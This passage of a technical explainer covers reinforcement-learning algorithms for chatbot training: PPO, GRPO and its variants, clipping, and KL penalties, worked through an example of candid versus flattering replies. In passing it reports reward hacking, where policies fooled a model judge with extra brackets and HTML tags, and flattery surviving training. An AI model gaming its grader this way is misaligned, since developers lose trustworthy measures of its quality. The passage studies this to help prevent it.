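REINFORCE needs new rollouts for every update, because its formula averages over replies from the current policy. Generating these rollouts is often the slowest part of training. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes several updates from each batch of rollouts, and it also estimates how much credit to give each token. OpenAI researchers published PPO in 2017 and later used it for InstructGPT.

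For this, PPO trains a second network, the value network, to predict the final reward from the text so far. Let $V_t$ be its prediction just before token $t$, and $r_t$ any reward that arrives with that token. The change in outlook at that token, and the advantage that PPO computes from such changes, are

$$
\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V_{t+1}-V_t,\qquad A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.
$$

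The discount $\gamma$ can make later rewards count for less, and $\lambda$ sets how far ahead the calculation looks. At $\lambda = 0$ it relies entirely on the value network's next prediction, which is steady but may be wrong. At $\lambda = 1$ it uses the actual reward, which is correct on average but noisy. Lambert gives 0.95 as the usual choice for $\lambda$.

Suppose each sentence of the candid reply is one token. The value network predicts a reward of 0.4 after the user's question and 0.7 after "Don't resign tomorrow", and the finished reply earns 0.8. The first sentence therefore raises the expected reward by 0.3, and the second raises it by 0.1. With $\gamma=1$ and $\lambda=0.95$, the first sentence has an advantage of 0.395 and the second 0.1, so the first gets most of the credit.

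Reusing rollouts creates a different problem. After the first update, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the replies. PPO tracks the difference with a probability ratio for each token,

$$
\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},
$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy at sampling time. It then maximises the average over tokens of an expression $L_t$ that limits the ratio on one side:

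$$
L_t=\begin{cases}
A_t\,\min(\rho_t,\;1+\varepsilon) & \text{for a positive advantage,}\\
A_t\,\max(\rho_t,\;1-\varepsilon) & \text{for a negative one.}
\end{cases}
$$

This limit is called the clip, and $\varepsilon$ is the clip range. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a ratio of 1.3 and a positive advantage, $L_t$ is $1.2A_t$ instead of $1.3A_t$, and it stays there if the token's probability rises further. Its gradient is therefore zero, so the token contributes nothing more to the updates from this batch.

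| Advantage | Ratio | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1.3 | No further push up |
| Positive | 0.7 | Still a push up |
| Negative | 0.7 | No further push down |
| Negative | 1.3 | Still a push down |

The clip therefore stops only changes that have already gone far enough in the intended direction. This token's ratio can still pass 1.3, because all tokens share the same weights and updates for other tokens can move it. On the first update from a fresh batch, every ratio is 1 and the clip has no effect. Lambert says two to six passes over each batch are typical.

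PPO uses a lot of memory because a typical setup holds the policy, the value network, the reference model and the reward model at once. For a chatbot with 7 billion parameters, these take up about 56 gigabytes, not counting the extra memory needed for training. Early training can also be unstable, because a poor value network gives poor advantage estimates. Developers therefore often start the value network from the reward model, whose predictions are already close to the actual rewards.

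### GRPO

DeepSeek researchers introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, in 2024. It drops the value network and compares the replies in a group with one another:

$$
A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.
$$

If the group for the job question contains one of each reply, the scores are 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.224.

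| Reply | Score | Minus the mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, candid | 0.8 | +0.3 | +1.34 |
| B, balanced | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.45 |
| C, flattering | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.34 |
| D, evasive | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.45 |

Some software divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when computing the standard deviation, which gives advantages of ±1.16 and ±0.39. This shrinks all of them in a group of four by the same factor, so it acts like a slightly smaller step.

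The group mean isn't strictly a valid baseline, because it includes the reply being scored. An older method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), avoids this by subtracting the average reward of the other replies. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses RLOO in its experiments. In the job example, RLOO gives +0.40, +0.13, −0.40 and −0.13. These are exactly four thirds of the figures in the table's third column, so including the reply changes the size of the update but not its direction.

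For each reply, GRPO then averages PPO's clipped expression over the tokens:

$$
\bar L_i=\frac{L_{i,1}+L_{i,2}+\dots+L_{i,|y_i|}}{|y_i|}.
$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in reply $i$, and $L_{i,t}$ combines the ratio of its $t$-th token, $\rho_{i,t}$, with the reply's advantage $A_i$. The update raises the mean of $\bar L_i$ over the group. Every token in a reply gets the same advantage, so when a flattering reply has a negative advantage, the update makes its sensible sentences less likely along with the flattery. Only comparison across many groups can separate the two. GRPO differs from the plain policy gradient by dividing by the standard deviation and the reply's length, and by clipping. These choices can favour some kinds of reply over others regardless of the grader's scores.

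### Dividing by the standard deviation

As with mixed rewards, standardising magnifies small gaps. The earlier reward model that scored the four replies 0.52, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.50 would produce exactly the same GRPO advantages as the original scores. This helps when the scores are close together and correct, but it magnifies errors just as much. If four nearly identical flattering replies score between 0.19 and 0.21 because the judge is inconsistent, the update reinforces the top-scoring one as strongly as it would a much better reply.

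Ling and colleagues tested a similar effect with penalties on length. Standardising the penalty within each group puts a correct answer of 10,000 tokens about as far behind one of 7,000 as an answer of 600 tokens is behind one of 300. They instead added a bonus that shrinks with length, so that differences in length between long answers hardly mattered. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter model that started at 54.7 per cent scored 48.7 per cent after training with the standardised penalty and 55.7 per cent with the bonus, at similar answer lengths. The test has only 30 questions and the two methods also differed in other ways, so the result supports the argument but does not prove it.

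With pass-or-fail rewards, the division also changes how much each prompt counts. If one answer in a group of eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. Liu and colleagues call this extra weight on prompts with nearly uniform results a difficulty bias. Their method, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), removes the division, so the advantages in the job example would be +0.3, +0.1, −0.3 and −0.1.

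*DisCO* (2025) shows that removing the division doesn't make all prompts count equally. If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, the overall weight on telling right answers from wrong ones is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ under GRPO and $p(1-p)$ under Dr. GRPO. A prompt that the model solves 10 per cent of the time counts 60 per cent as much as one it solves half the time under GRPO, but only 36 per cent as much under Dr. GRPO. A developer who wants more emphasis on hard prompts may prefer to keep the division. The experiments with mixed rewards also gave conflicting results on whether dropping it helps.

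### Dividing by the length

GRPO divides each reply's contribution by its number of tokens. If a flattering reply has an advantage of −1.34, each of its tokens gets a push of −0.067 when the reply is 20 tokens long and −0.0067 when it is 200 tokens long. Long bad replies therefore get a weaker correction per token than short ones. Among good replies, the short ones get more encouragement per token.

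Liu and colleagues found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula does not include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every text block has the same length and the division is harmless.

To test this, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead of the reply's length. Replies kept getting longer under GRPO even as the reward improved more slowly, but their length levelled off under Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO also made incorrect replies to test questions much shorter, with no loss of accuracy. Both divisions changed at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either, but the result is consistent with the length argument. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found further support using a simpler training method with the same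 flaw. The model trained on both right and wrong replies wrote longer answers than the one trained only on right ones.

Liu and colleagues argue that the formula may have caused some of the steady growth in the length of replies from DeepSeek's R1-Zero during training. Many people took this growth as a sign that the model was learning to reflect. Liu and colleagues also found that R1-Zero's base model already wrote remarks such as "wait" and "Aha" before any reinforcement learning.

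*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses another correction. It adds up the contributions of all the tokens in the batch and divides by their total number, so every token counts equally. The team had noticed that very long replies full of gibberish and repetition received little penalty. Lambert warns that this rule can also favour wordiness, because long replies contribute more to the update.

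The evidence on length comes from mathematics, but the division works the same way with a reward model or a judge. If a chatbot's replies grow longer during training, its developer should check the code for this division as well as the grader.

### Clipping and rare words

The clip's bias towards common tokens, described earlier for random rewards, can also reduce variety when the rewards are real. With a clip range of 0.2, a token with a probability of 1 per cent can rise to 1.2 per cent before the update stops pushing it up. A token at 90 per cent has a nominal limit of 108 per cent, so the clip doesn't restrict its rise. If the clip held exactly, a token would need at least 22 batches to climb from 1 to 50 per cent.

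The DAPO team saw the consequences of the upper limit when they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with GRPO. Entropy fell quickly, and the replies in some groups became nearly identical. When replies are that similar, there is little to compare, and the model may never try a better approach. The team raised the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28, and entropy stayed higher. The change reduces the minimum number of batches a token needs to rise from 1 to 50 per cent probability to 16. They did not change the lower limit, because loosening it would have let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero.

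They report the model's score on the 2024 AIME as they added each change to the previous ones.

| Training method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + ignore replies cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + higher upper clip limit | 38 |
| + gradual penalty for very long replies | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 |

The two changes to the update formula, the clip limit and the token weights, added 3 of the 20 points. Dynamic sampling, which replaces uniform groups, added 8, and changes to the handling of very long replies added 9. These shares may depend on the order in which the changes were added, but the choice of prompts and rewards seems to have mattered more than the formula DAPO is known for.

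Inside the range that clipping permits, the ratio also favours tokens whose probability is already rising, because it multiplies the size of each token's update. When the advantage is positive, a token whose probability has risen by 15 per cent gets 1.15 times the normal update, while one whose probability has fallen by 30 per cent gets 0.7 times. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) describes this as a self-reinforcing loop.

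When the Chinese company MiniMax trained its M1 model, clipping limited what the model learned from words such as "However", "Recheck" and "Wait", which often mark a point where it reconsiders its reasoning (*MiniMax-M1*, 2025). The starting model rarely used these words, and their probability ratios jumped after the first update on a batch. MiniMax made 16 updates per batch, and the clip removed these words from the later ones. Raising the clip's upper limit helped less than it had for DAPO.

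MiniMax's solution, CISPO, limits the token's weight instead of discarding its push. It maximises the average over all tokens of

$$
\mathrm{sg}\big[\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t})\big]\,A_i\,\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t}),
$$

where $\mathrm{clip}$ replaces a ratio outside the permitted range with the nearest limit, and $\mathrm{sg}$ means that the system treats the result as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. With a ratio of 1.3 and an upper limit of 1.2, PPO gives a token with a positive advantage no push, whereas CISPO gives it a push with a weight of 1.2. Lambert describes this as a trade-off, since the cap slightly distorts the average update but reduces its noise and lets every token contribute.

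In MiniMax's comparison on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, CISPO matched DAPO's score on the 2024 AIME in half as many steps. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that CISPO had the best final performance among recent algorithms in ScaleRL, a separate comparison. These experiments didn't study advice or flattery, but clipping could also slow a chatbot's learning to turn from praising a plan to warning about it, if that turn begins with a rare "However".

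The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes other, gentler methods. Some weaken the update gradually as the ratio moves away from 1, and one updates only the tokens the model was least certain about.

### One ratio for the whole reply

In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) object to GRPO's use of a separate probability ratio for each token. Such a ratio corrects for outdated samples only on average over many samples, and GRPO has just one sampled token at each position in a reply. They argue that the ratios therefore add noise, which builds up over long replies and can make a model collapse. In their experience at Alibaba's Qwen team, going back to an earlier checkpoint after a collapse often didn't rescue the run.

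Their method, GSPO, gives the whole reply one ratio, the geometric mean of its token ratios:

$$
s_i=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\rho_{i,t}\Big)^{1/|y_i|}.
$$

If a reply has four tokens with ratios of 1.5, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.9, their product is 1.08 and $s_i$ is 1.019. GRPO with a positive advantage and a clip range of 0.2 would drop the first token and give the others unequal weights. GSPO gives all four the same weight, or drops the entire reply if $s_i$ is out of range. In a reply thousands of tokens long, most of the changes cancel out, so the range has to be tiny, and Zheng and colleagues allowed $s_i$ between 0.9997 and 1.0004.

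The Qwen team developed GSPO partly for mixture-of-experts models, which run only a few of their subnetworks, or experts, for each token. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a single update changed about 10 per cent of the experts that processed the same reply, so token ratios varied widely. To train such models with GRPO, the team had been recording which experts handled each token and forcing the updated model to use them again. GSPO didn't need this, and with the same computation it scored higher than GRPO in mathematics and programming while clipping about 100 times as many tokens.

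In an independent test, *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained the same kind of Qwen3 model with GSPO, then again with the clip but without the ratio as a weight. The learning curves mostly overlapped, so GSPO's benefit probably comes from leaving out whole replies that have drifted too far, rather than from a better correction for outdated samples.

A drawback of the method, as *HISPO* (2026) points out, is that it treats a long chain of reasoning as one unit, however much its parts differ. For multi-turn conversations, where some replies may deserve more credit than others, Zheng and colleagues offer a variant that keeps the shared ratio but lets each token have its own advantage.

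### Stale rollouts and rounding errors

Rollouts go stale when the policy changes between writing a reply and learning from it, as in the DeepSeek and Prime Intellect systems. In principle, weighting each sample by the ratio of its new probability to its old one corrects for this. If the probability of the flattering reply has fallen from 50 to 40 per cent since the system sampled it, each old sample should count 0.8 times. But the exact ratio for a whole reply is the product of its token ratios, which can become extreme when the reply is long. If each of 1,000 tokens became 1 per cent more likely, the product would be about 21,000, and that one reply would dominate the batch.

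Developers therefore accept an approximate correction. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) compares several, including token weights with and without a cap, PPO's clip, and a rule that accepts or rejects each reply as a whole. Developers also limit how old a rollout can be. *RLAX* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Apple with settings for how often the machines that generate replies fetch new weights and how many versions out of date a reply may be. The system usually fetches weights every 16 versions and accepts replies up to 32 versions old. Removing the age limit would waste the least machine time but make training less stable.

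Even fresh rollouts can have the wrong ratio. Developers usually generate text with one program, built for speed, and train with another. With identical weights, the two should assign every token the same probability, so the ratio should be exactly 1. Zhou and colleagues found that it wasn't, because the two programs divide up the work differently and so add numbers in different orders. The order matters because computers round after each addition. With three significant figures, for example, starting at 1,000 and adding 4 twice gives 1,000, but adding 4 and 4 first and then 1,000 gives 1,010.

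The errors are small, but they affect the ratio for every token. MiniMax reports that such a mismatch kept the reward from rising until its engineers fixed it. A common remedy is to have the training program recompute the old probabilities, so that both halves of the ratio come from the same software, but the replies still come from the generating program's slightly different distribution. Apple's system also recomputes the old probabilities, using calculations arranged to match the generator's. Zheng and colleagues expect GSPO to tolerate the mismatch better, because an average over a whole reply is less sensitive to errors in single tokens.

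Ordinary programming mistakes can be harder to notice, because training continues while the model learns the wrong thing. Lambert's examples include attaching the reward to the blank padding after a reply instead of to its last token, and using old probabilities in place of current ones, which holds the ratio near 1 and disables the clip. He suggests watching the share of clipped tokens. In PPO, a share of zero means the clip never applies, and a share above half means the policy is changing too fast.

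### Algorithms named in 2026

MiniMax still uses its own algorithm, CISPO. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes training with a version that has an upper limit on the ratio but no lower limit above zero. Among research projects, *ACLArena* (2026) uses GSPO for all its tasks, and *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) uses it because GRPO is unstable on mixture-of-experts models. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2026) uses DAPO without dynamic sampling, the step that had added most to DAPO's score. Plesner and colleagues (2026) still use GRPO in their experiments with inexpensive judges. These examples show that several algorithms are in use, but only the MiniMax report describes a company's own line of models, so they don't show which algorithm most chatbot developers prefer.

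## The reference model and the KL penalty

PPO's clip limits how far the policy can move on one batch of rollouts, but over thousands of batches the policy can still end up far from where it began. The KL penalty discourages this because it grows with the policy's total distance from the reference model.

### Measuring the distance

The KL divergence in the training objective is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over every reply the policy could write. Nobody can list all those replies, so the training system estimates the average from its rollouts. It runs each one through both models and adds up the differences in log-probability, token by token:

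$$
\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_t\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big].
$$

Suppose the three tokens of a short reply have probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 under the policy and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 under the reference model. The differences in natural log probability are 0.69, 0 and 0.41. They sum to 1.10, so the policy is three times as likely as the reference model to write this reply.

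### From melodies to chatbots

The KL penalty came to text generation from work on music. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) used small networks to generate melodies, or molecules written as strings of characters. A network trained only on existing tunes tended to produce melodies that wandered. Rules of music theory could serve as a reward, but they don't capture everything that makes a tune pleasant, and the researchers warned that hand-written rewards often can't be fully trusted. They therefore trained the network to maximise the reward minus its divergence from a frozen copy of the original network. The resulting melodies were rated higher than the original network's, and more of the molecules were valid.

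They also described a simpler version, which rewards outputs to which the frozen copy assigns high probability. The best policy under this version always makes the same choice in the same situation. The full divergence also includes the policy's entropy, so penalising it encourages varied outputs as well as familiar ones.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the penalty to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, using a reward model trained on human choices. Runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. So for some experiments, the researchers chose a target distance and adjusted $\beta$ during training, raising it when the policy was too far away and lowering it when the policy was too close.

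Ouyang and colleagues kept the penalty for InstructGPT and subtracted it from the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the reward model's score is added at the end of the reply and each token has its own share of the penalty. If the three-token reply scores 0.8 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the rewards for its tokens are −0.07, 0 and 0.76, which total 0.69. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) shows that, without discounting, penalising each token this way is equivalent to penalising the whole reply.

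### The best policy under a penalty

For a single prompt, the objective is

$$
J(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.
$$

Writing $r(y)$ as $\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$ combines the two sums into one:

$$
J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.
$$

Now define a new distribution,

$$
\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.
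$$

The objective then becomes $\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is highest when $\pi=\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the reference model with each reply's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the results rescaled to sum to one. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) argues for that reading.

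In the job example, treating the four replies as the only ones, the formula gives these results.

| | A, candid | B, balanced | C, flattering | D, evasive | Average score | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 30% | 50% | 10% | 0.40 | 0 |
| $\beta=1$ | 15% | 36% | 40% | 10% | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| $\beta=0.3$ | 29% | 44% | 19% | 8% | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| $\beta=0.1$ | 70% | 28% | 1% | 1% | 0.73 | 1.27 |
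| No penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.80 | 2.30 |

With $\beta=1$, flattery is still the most common reply, even though the grader gave it the lowest score and training reached the optimum. The reference model produces flattery five times as often as candour. The grader scores candour only 0.6 higher, which multiplies the odds of candour by $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.8. Candour becomes more common than flattery only when $\beta$ is below about 0.37. A chatbot that still flatters after training may therefore do so because its reference model did, and the developer could replace a good grader without fixing the problem.

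Changing the reference model can fix it. If supervised fine-tuning had produced a model that was candid 50 per cent of the time and flattering 10 per cent, training with the same grader and $\beta=1$ would make it candid 58 per cent of the time and flattering 6 per cent.

Habits that don't affect the score also persist. Two replies with the same score keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model, so if half of its good answers begin with a greeting and the greeting doesn't affect the score, half of the best policy's good answers will too. Clay and colleagues accordingly describe training under the penalty as redistributing probability within what the model already does.

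The penalty also limits how common a rare reply can become. With scores between 0 and 1, training can multiply the odds of one reply over another by at most $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 for $\beta=1$ and about 22,000 for $\beta=0.1$. A reply that the reference model writes once in a million times could reach only about 2 per cent of replies at $\beta=0.1$. This limit holds back unusually good new answers as much as strange text that the grader wrongly scores highly.

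### Estimators, and where the penalty goes

Researchers call the log-ratio estimate K1. Two popular alternatives use the ratio $w=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$:

$$
\mathrm{K1}=-\log w,\qquad \mathrm{K2}=\tfrac12(\log w)^2,\qquad \mathrm{K3}=w-1-\log w.
$$

The average of $w$ over the policy's replies is 1, so K3 has the same average as K1. K2's average differs slightly from the true KL divergence. For the policy that is best at $\beta=1$, a single sampled reply gives these estimates.

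| Sampled reply | K1 | K2 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, candid | 0.375 | 0.070 | 0.062 |
| B, balanced | 0.175 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| C, flattering | −0.225 | 0.025 | 0.027 |
| D, evasive | −0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Average over the policy | 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.025 |

K3 is never negative and varies much less than K1, so many developers prefer it. It loses its variance advantage when the policy and the reference model are far apart. Under the policy for $\beta=0.1$, the divergence is about 1.3, but one flattering sample would give a K3 estimate of about 53.

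Developers can use an estimate in two ways. They can subtract it from the reward, as for InstructGPT, or add it to the training loss and let the software differentiate it, as GRPO does. The two sound equivalent, but Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that they aren't. If $f$ is the estimate, the gradient of its average has two parts:

$$
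\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[f(y)]=\mathbb{E}\big[f(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta f(y)\big].
$$

The first part comes from changes in which replies the policy writes, and the second from changes in the estimate for a given reply. Subtracting $f$ from the reward gives only the first part, and adding it to the loss gives only the second. For K1, the second part averages to zero, for the same reason that a baseline does. K1 therefore gives the right gradient when subtracted from the reward, but when added to the loss it contributes noise and no penalty. K2 gives the right gradient for a single choice when added to the loss.

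K3 in the loss penalises a different quantity, the divergence with the two models swapped, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$. That changes the best policy to

$$
\pi^*_{\mathrm{rev}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)},
$$

where $\lambda$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. In the job example with $\beta=1$, the result is almost the same as before. With $\beta=0.1$, the four replies end at 75, 14, 8 and 2 per cent, so flattery is about nine times as common as under the intended penalty. The swapped divergence averages over the reference model's replies, and so it heavily penalises a policy for abandoning something the reference model often says.

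Training software usually applies these estimates to a reply token by token. Tang and Munos point out that the loss version then also leaves out how an early token affects the divergence at later tokens. They found such problems in widely used open-source training software and in the published pseudocode for GRPO.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested the four combinations of K1 and K3 on mathematics problems. They used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1.

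| | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Correct gradient, stable | No penalty on average, often unstable |
| K3 | Wrong gradient, partial or complete collapse | Swapped penalty, stable |

With $\beta=0.05$, K1 in the reward outperformed K3 in the loss, the other stable option. For the Qwen model, the average relative gain was 6 per cent on mathematics tests and 19 per cent on college physics, chemistry and biology. For the Llama model, it was 16 per cent on mathematics and 4 per cent on the science questions. The correct gradient helped both models, but only the Qwen results suggest that it mainly helps with unfamiliar subjects.

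*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found that K2 was stable but K1 and K3 were not. K1's estimates fell below zero as the policy drifted unchecked, and K3's gradients spiked. The paper studied diffusion language models, which most chatbots don't use, but the result fits the algebra for penalties in the loss.

### Refreshing the reference model

As the policy improves, its distance from a frozen reference model grows, and the penalty can eventually outweigh the reward. Some developers therefore replace the reference model with the current policy from time to time. If every round of training reaches its optimum, each round multiplies a reply's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so $i$ rounds produce the same policy as one round with a penalty of $\beta/i$. Ten rounds at $\beta=1$ would reduce flattery in the job example from 50 per cent to 1 per cent,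 as would one round at $\beta=0.1$. But if a faulty grader had swapped the scores for candour and flattery, the ten rounds would raise flattery to 92 per cent, because each new reference model would include the damage from the previous round.

In practice, refreshing can do better than the formula predicts. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained four models to summarise Reddit posts, with a larger reward model in place of human judgement. Refreshing the reference model raised the share of summaries that beat the human-written ones from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, and by 8 and 16 points for two others. For the fourth, the share started at 82.5 per cent and fell by half a point. For the smallest Pythia model, no fixed value of $\beta$ matched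 refreshing.

They think the difference comes from the time spent training after the reward levels off in each round. The policy then settles in a region where small changes to its weights barely affect the score, and the reward model made fewer mistakes there. The advantage did not carry over to their chat experiments, where refreshing helped one model slightly and did worse than an ordinary penalty for two.

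*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) refreshes the reference model gradually, as a moving average of the policy's weights. In *RLP*, Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) use a similar average as a comparison model, to measure whether a chain of thought helps a model predict the next token. At every step, the comparison model keeps 99.9 per cent of its old weights and takes 0.1 per cent from the current model. They argue that a frozen copy would become too different to be informative, while a copy with no lag would leave nothing to compare. Likewise, a KL penalty is always zero if the reference model is the current policy.

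### Dropping the penalty

According to Ackermann and colleagues, developers who train on rule-based rewards have generally dropped the penalty. They give the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams as examples, and say the Kimi team kept it for stability. The main argument for dropping it is that a model learning to reason at length may have to move far from a starting model that can't yet do so. A program that checks sums is also harder to fool than a reward model, so the penalty is less necessary. Without it, the system doesn't have to store the reference model or run every rollout through it.

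These arguments are weaker for ordinary chat, where graders are easier to exploit and don't score every aspect of good manners. The reference model is the only part of the objective that preserves the habits no grader scores.

Ackermann and colleagues compared training with and without the penalty under three kinds of grader. The first two used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and their figures are percentages of correct answers. The chat figures are the percentages of replies that a model judge preferred to a fixed set of comparison replies.

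| Task and grader | Parameters (billions) | Before | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems, program | 0.5 | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Word problems, program | 1.5 | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Word problems, model judge | 0.5 | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Word problems, model judge | 1.5 | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 0.5 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
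| Chat, reward model | 1.5 | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Chat, reward model | 3 | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |

With the program as grader, the penalty lowered accuracy by 8 points for the smaller model and made almost no difference for the larger one. With the other two graders, it helped every time. The worst result came from training the 1.5-billion-parameter model with a model judge and no penalty, where accuracy fell from 37.5 to 1.9 per cent. The judge had the correct answers, but policies learned to fool it with extra brackets and HTML tags.

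Ackermann and colleagues' method, gradient regularisation, did best in every row without using a reference model. It penalises the size of the reward's gradient, which steers training away from narrow peaks in the score, where they expect many of the grader's mistakes to lie. The method can therefore protect a policy from a bad grader without keeping it close to its starting point. But they tested only small models, and they warn that the method could favour a mistake that the grader makes consistently over a wide range of replies. It also doesn't encourage the policy to keep replying in the manner it did before training.

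Whether the KL penalty prevents over-optimisation or only delays it depends partly on $\beta$. The penalty limits how far the policy eventually moves from the reference model, but if that limit lies beyond the point where true quality peaks, the policy still passes the peak, only later. Ackermann and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues' experiments as evidence that the penalty slows training and may not improve the result, but their own chat experiments suggest a benefit. Their runs with a penalty finished 4 to 9 points higher than those without, even though they stopped each run early based on its win rate during training, so the runs without a penalty did not have to continue into decline. Part of that gap may come from tuning, since they tried several penalty strengths and kept the best, while the runs without a penalty had no strength to tune.

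The penalty can also help when rollouts are out of date. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a number puzzle with replies from policies up to 5, 10 or 20 versions old. Both stable forms of the penalty steadied runs that were unstable without one. The experiments used $\beta=0.005$. A penalty this weak barely changes the best policy for a pass-or-fail reward, so the benefit probably came from smoother updates.

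### Staying close without a penalty

Reinforcement learning may keep a model fairly close to its starting point even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO with pass-or-fail rewards and no KL term. They tried dozens of settings and tested the models on unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge and instruction following. At similar performance on the new task, the GRPO models kept almost all their earlier abilities, while the fine-tuned models lost much more.

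The divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. A simple curve accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96 per cent in a small image-recognition experiment. The divergence predicted forgetting best when it was averaged over the starting model's replies, which is the swapped version that K3 penalises in the loss. In the image experiment, the usual version did almost as well.

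Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to where the training replies come from. Reinforcement learning reinforces replies the model already writes, whereas fine-tuning can pull it towards text it would rarely write. To rule out the effect of penalising wrong answers, they trained a model only on its own correct answers, and it forgot about as little as a model trained with GRPO. In the image experiment, fine-tuning on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the starting model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

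They also prove, under simplifying conditions, that with pass-or-fail rewards the policy gradient reaches the perfect policy closest to the starting model. Suppose the grader in the job example passes the candid and balanced replies and fails the other two. The closest perfect policy keeps the candid and balanced replies in their original ratio, at 25 and 75 per cent, with a divergence of 0.92. A model fine-tuned only on candid replies would also pass every time, but with a divergence of 2.30. Actual updates only approximate this result. In the simplified update used earlier, the balanced reply gets three times the push of the candid one because it is three times as common, so its share would end above 75 per cent.

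The proof doesn't cover graded scores, which most chat graders give. With the original scores and no penalty, the best policy gives the candid reply every time, even if it scores only slightly higher than the balanced reply, and the divergence reaches the full 2.30. The experiments also rewarded correct answers and measured forgetting, not reward hacking. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiment with the model judge, the policy also learned from its own replies, yet its accuracy still fell to 1.9 per cent.

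## How rewarded behaviour spreads beyond the training prompts

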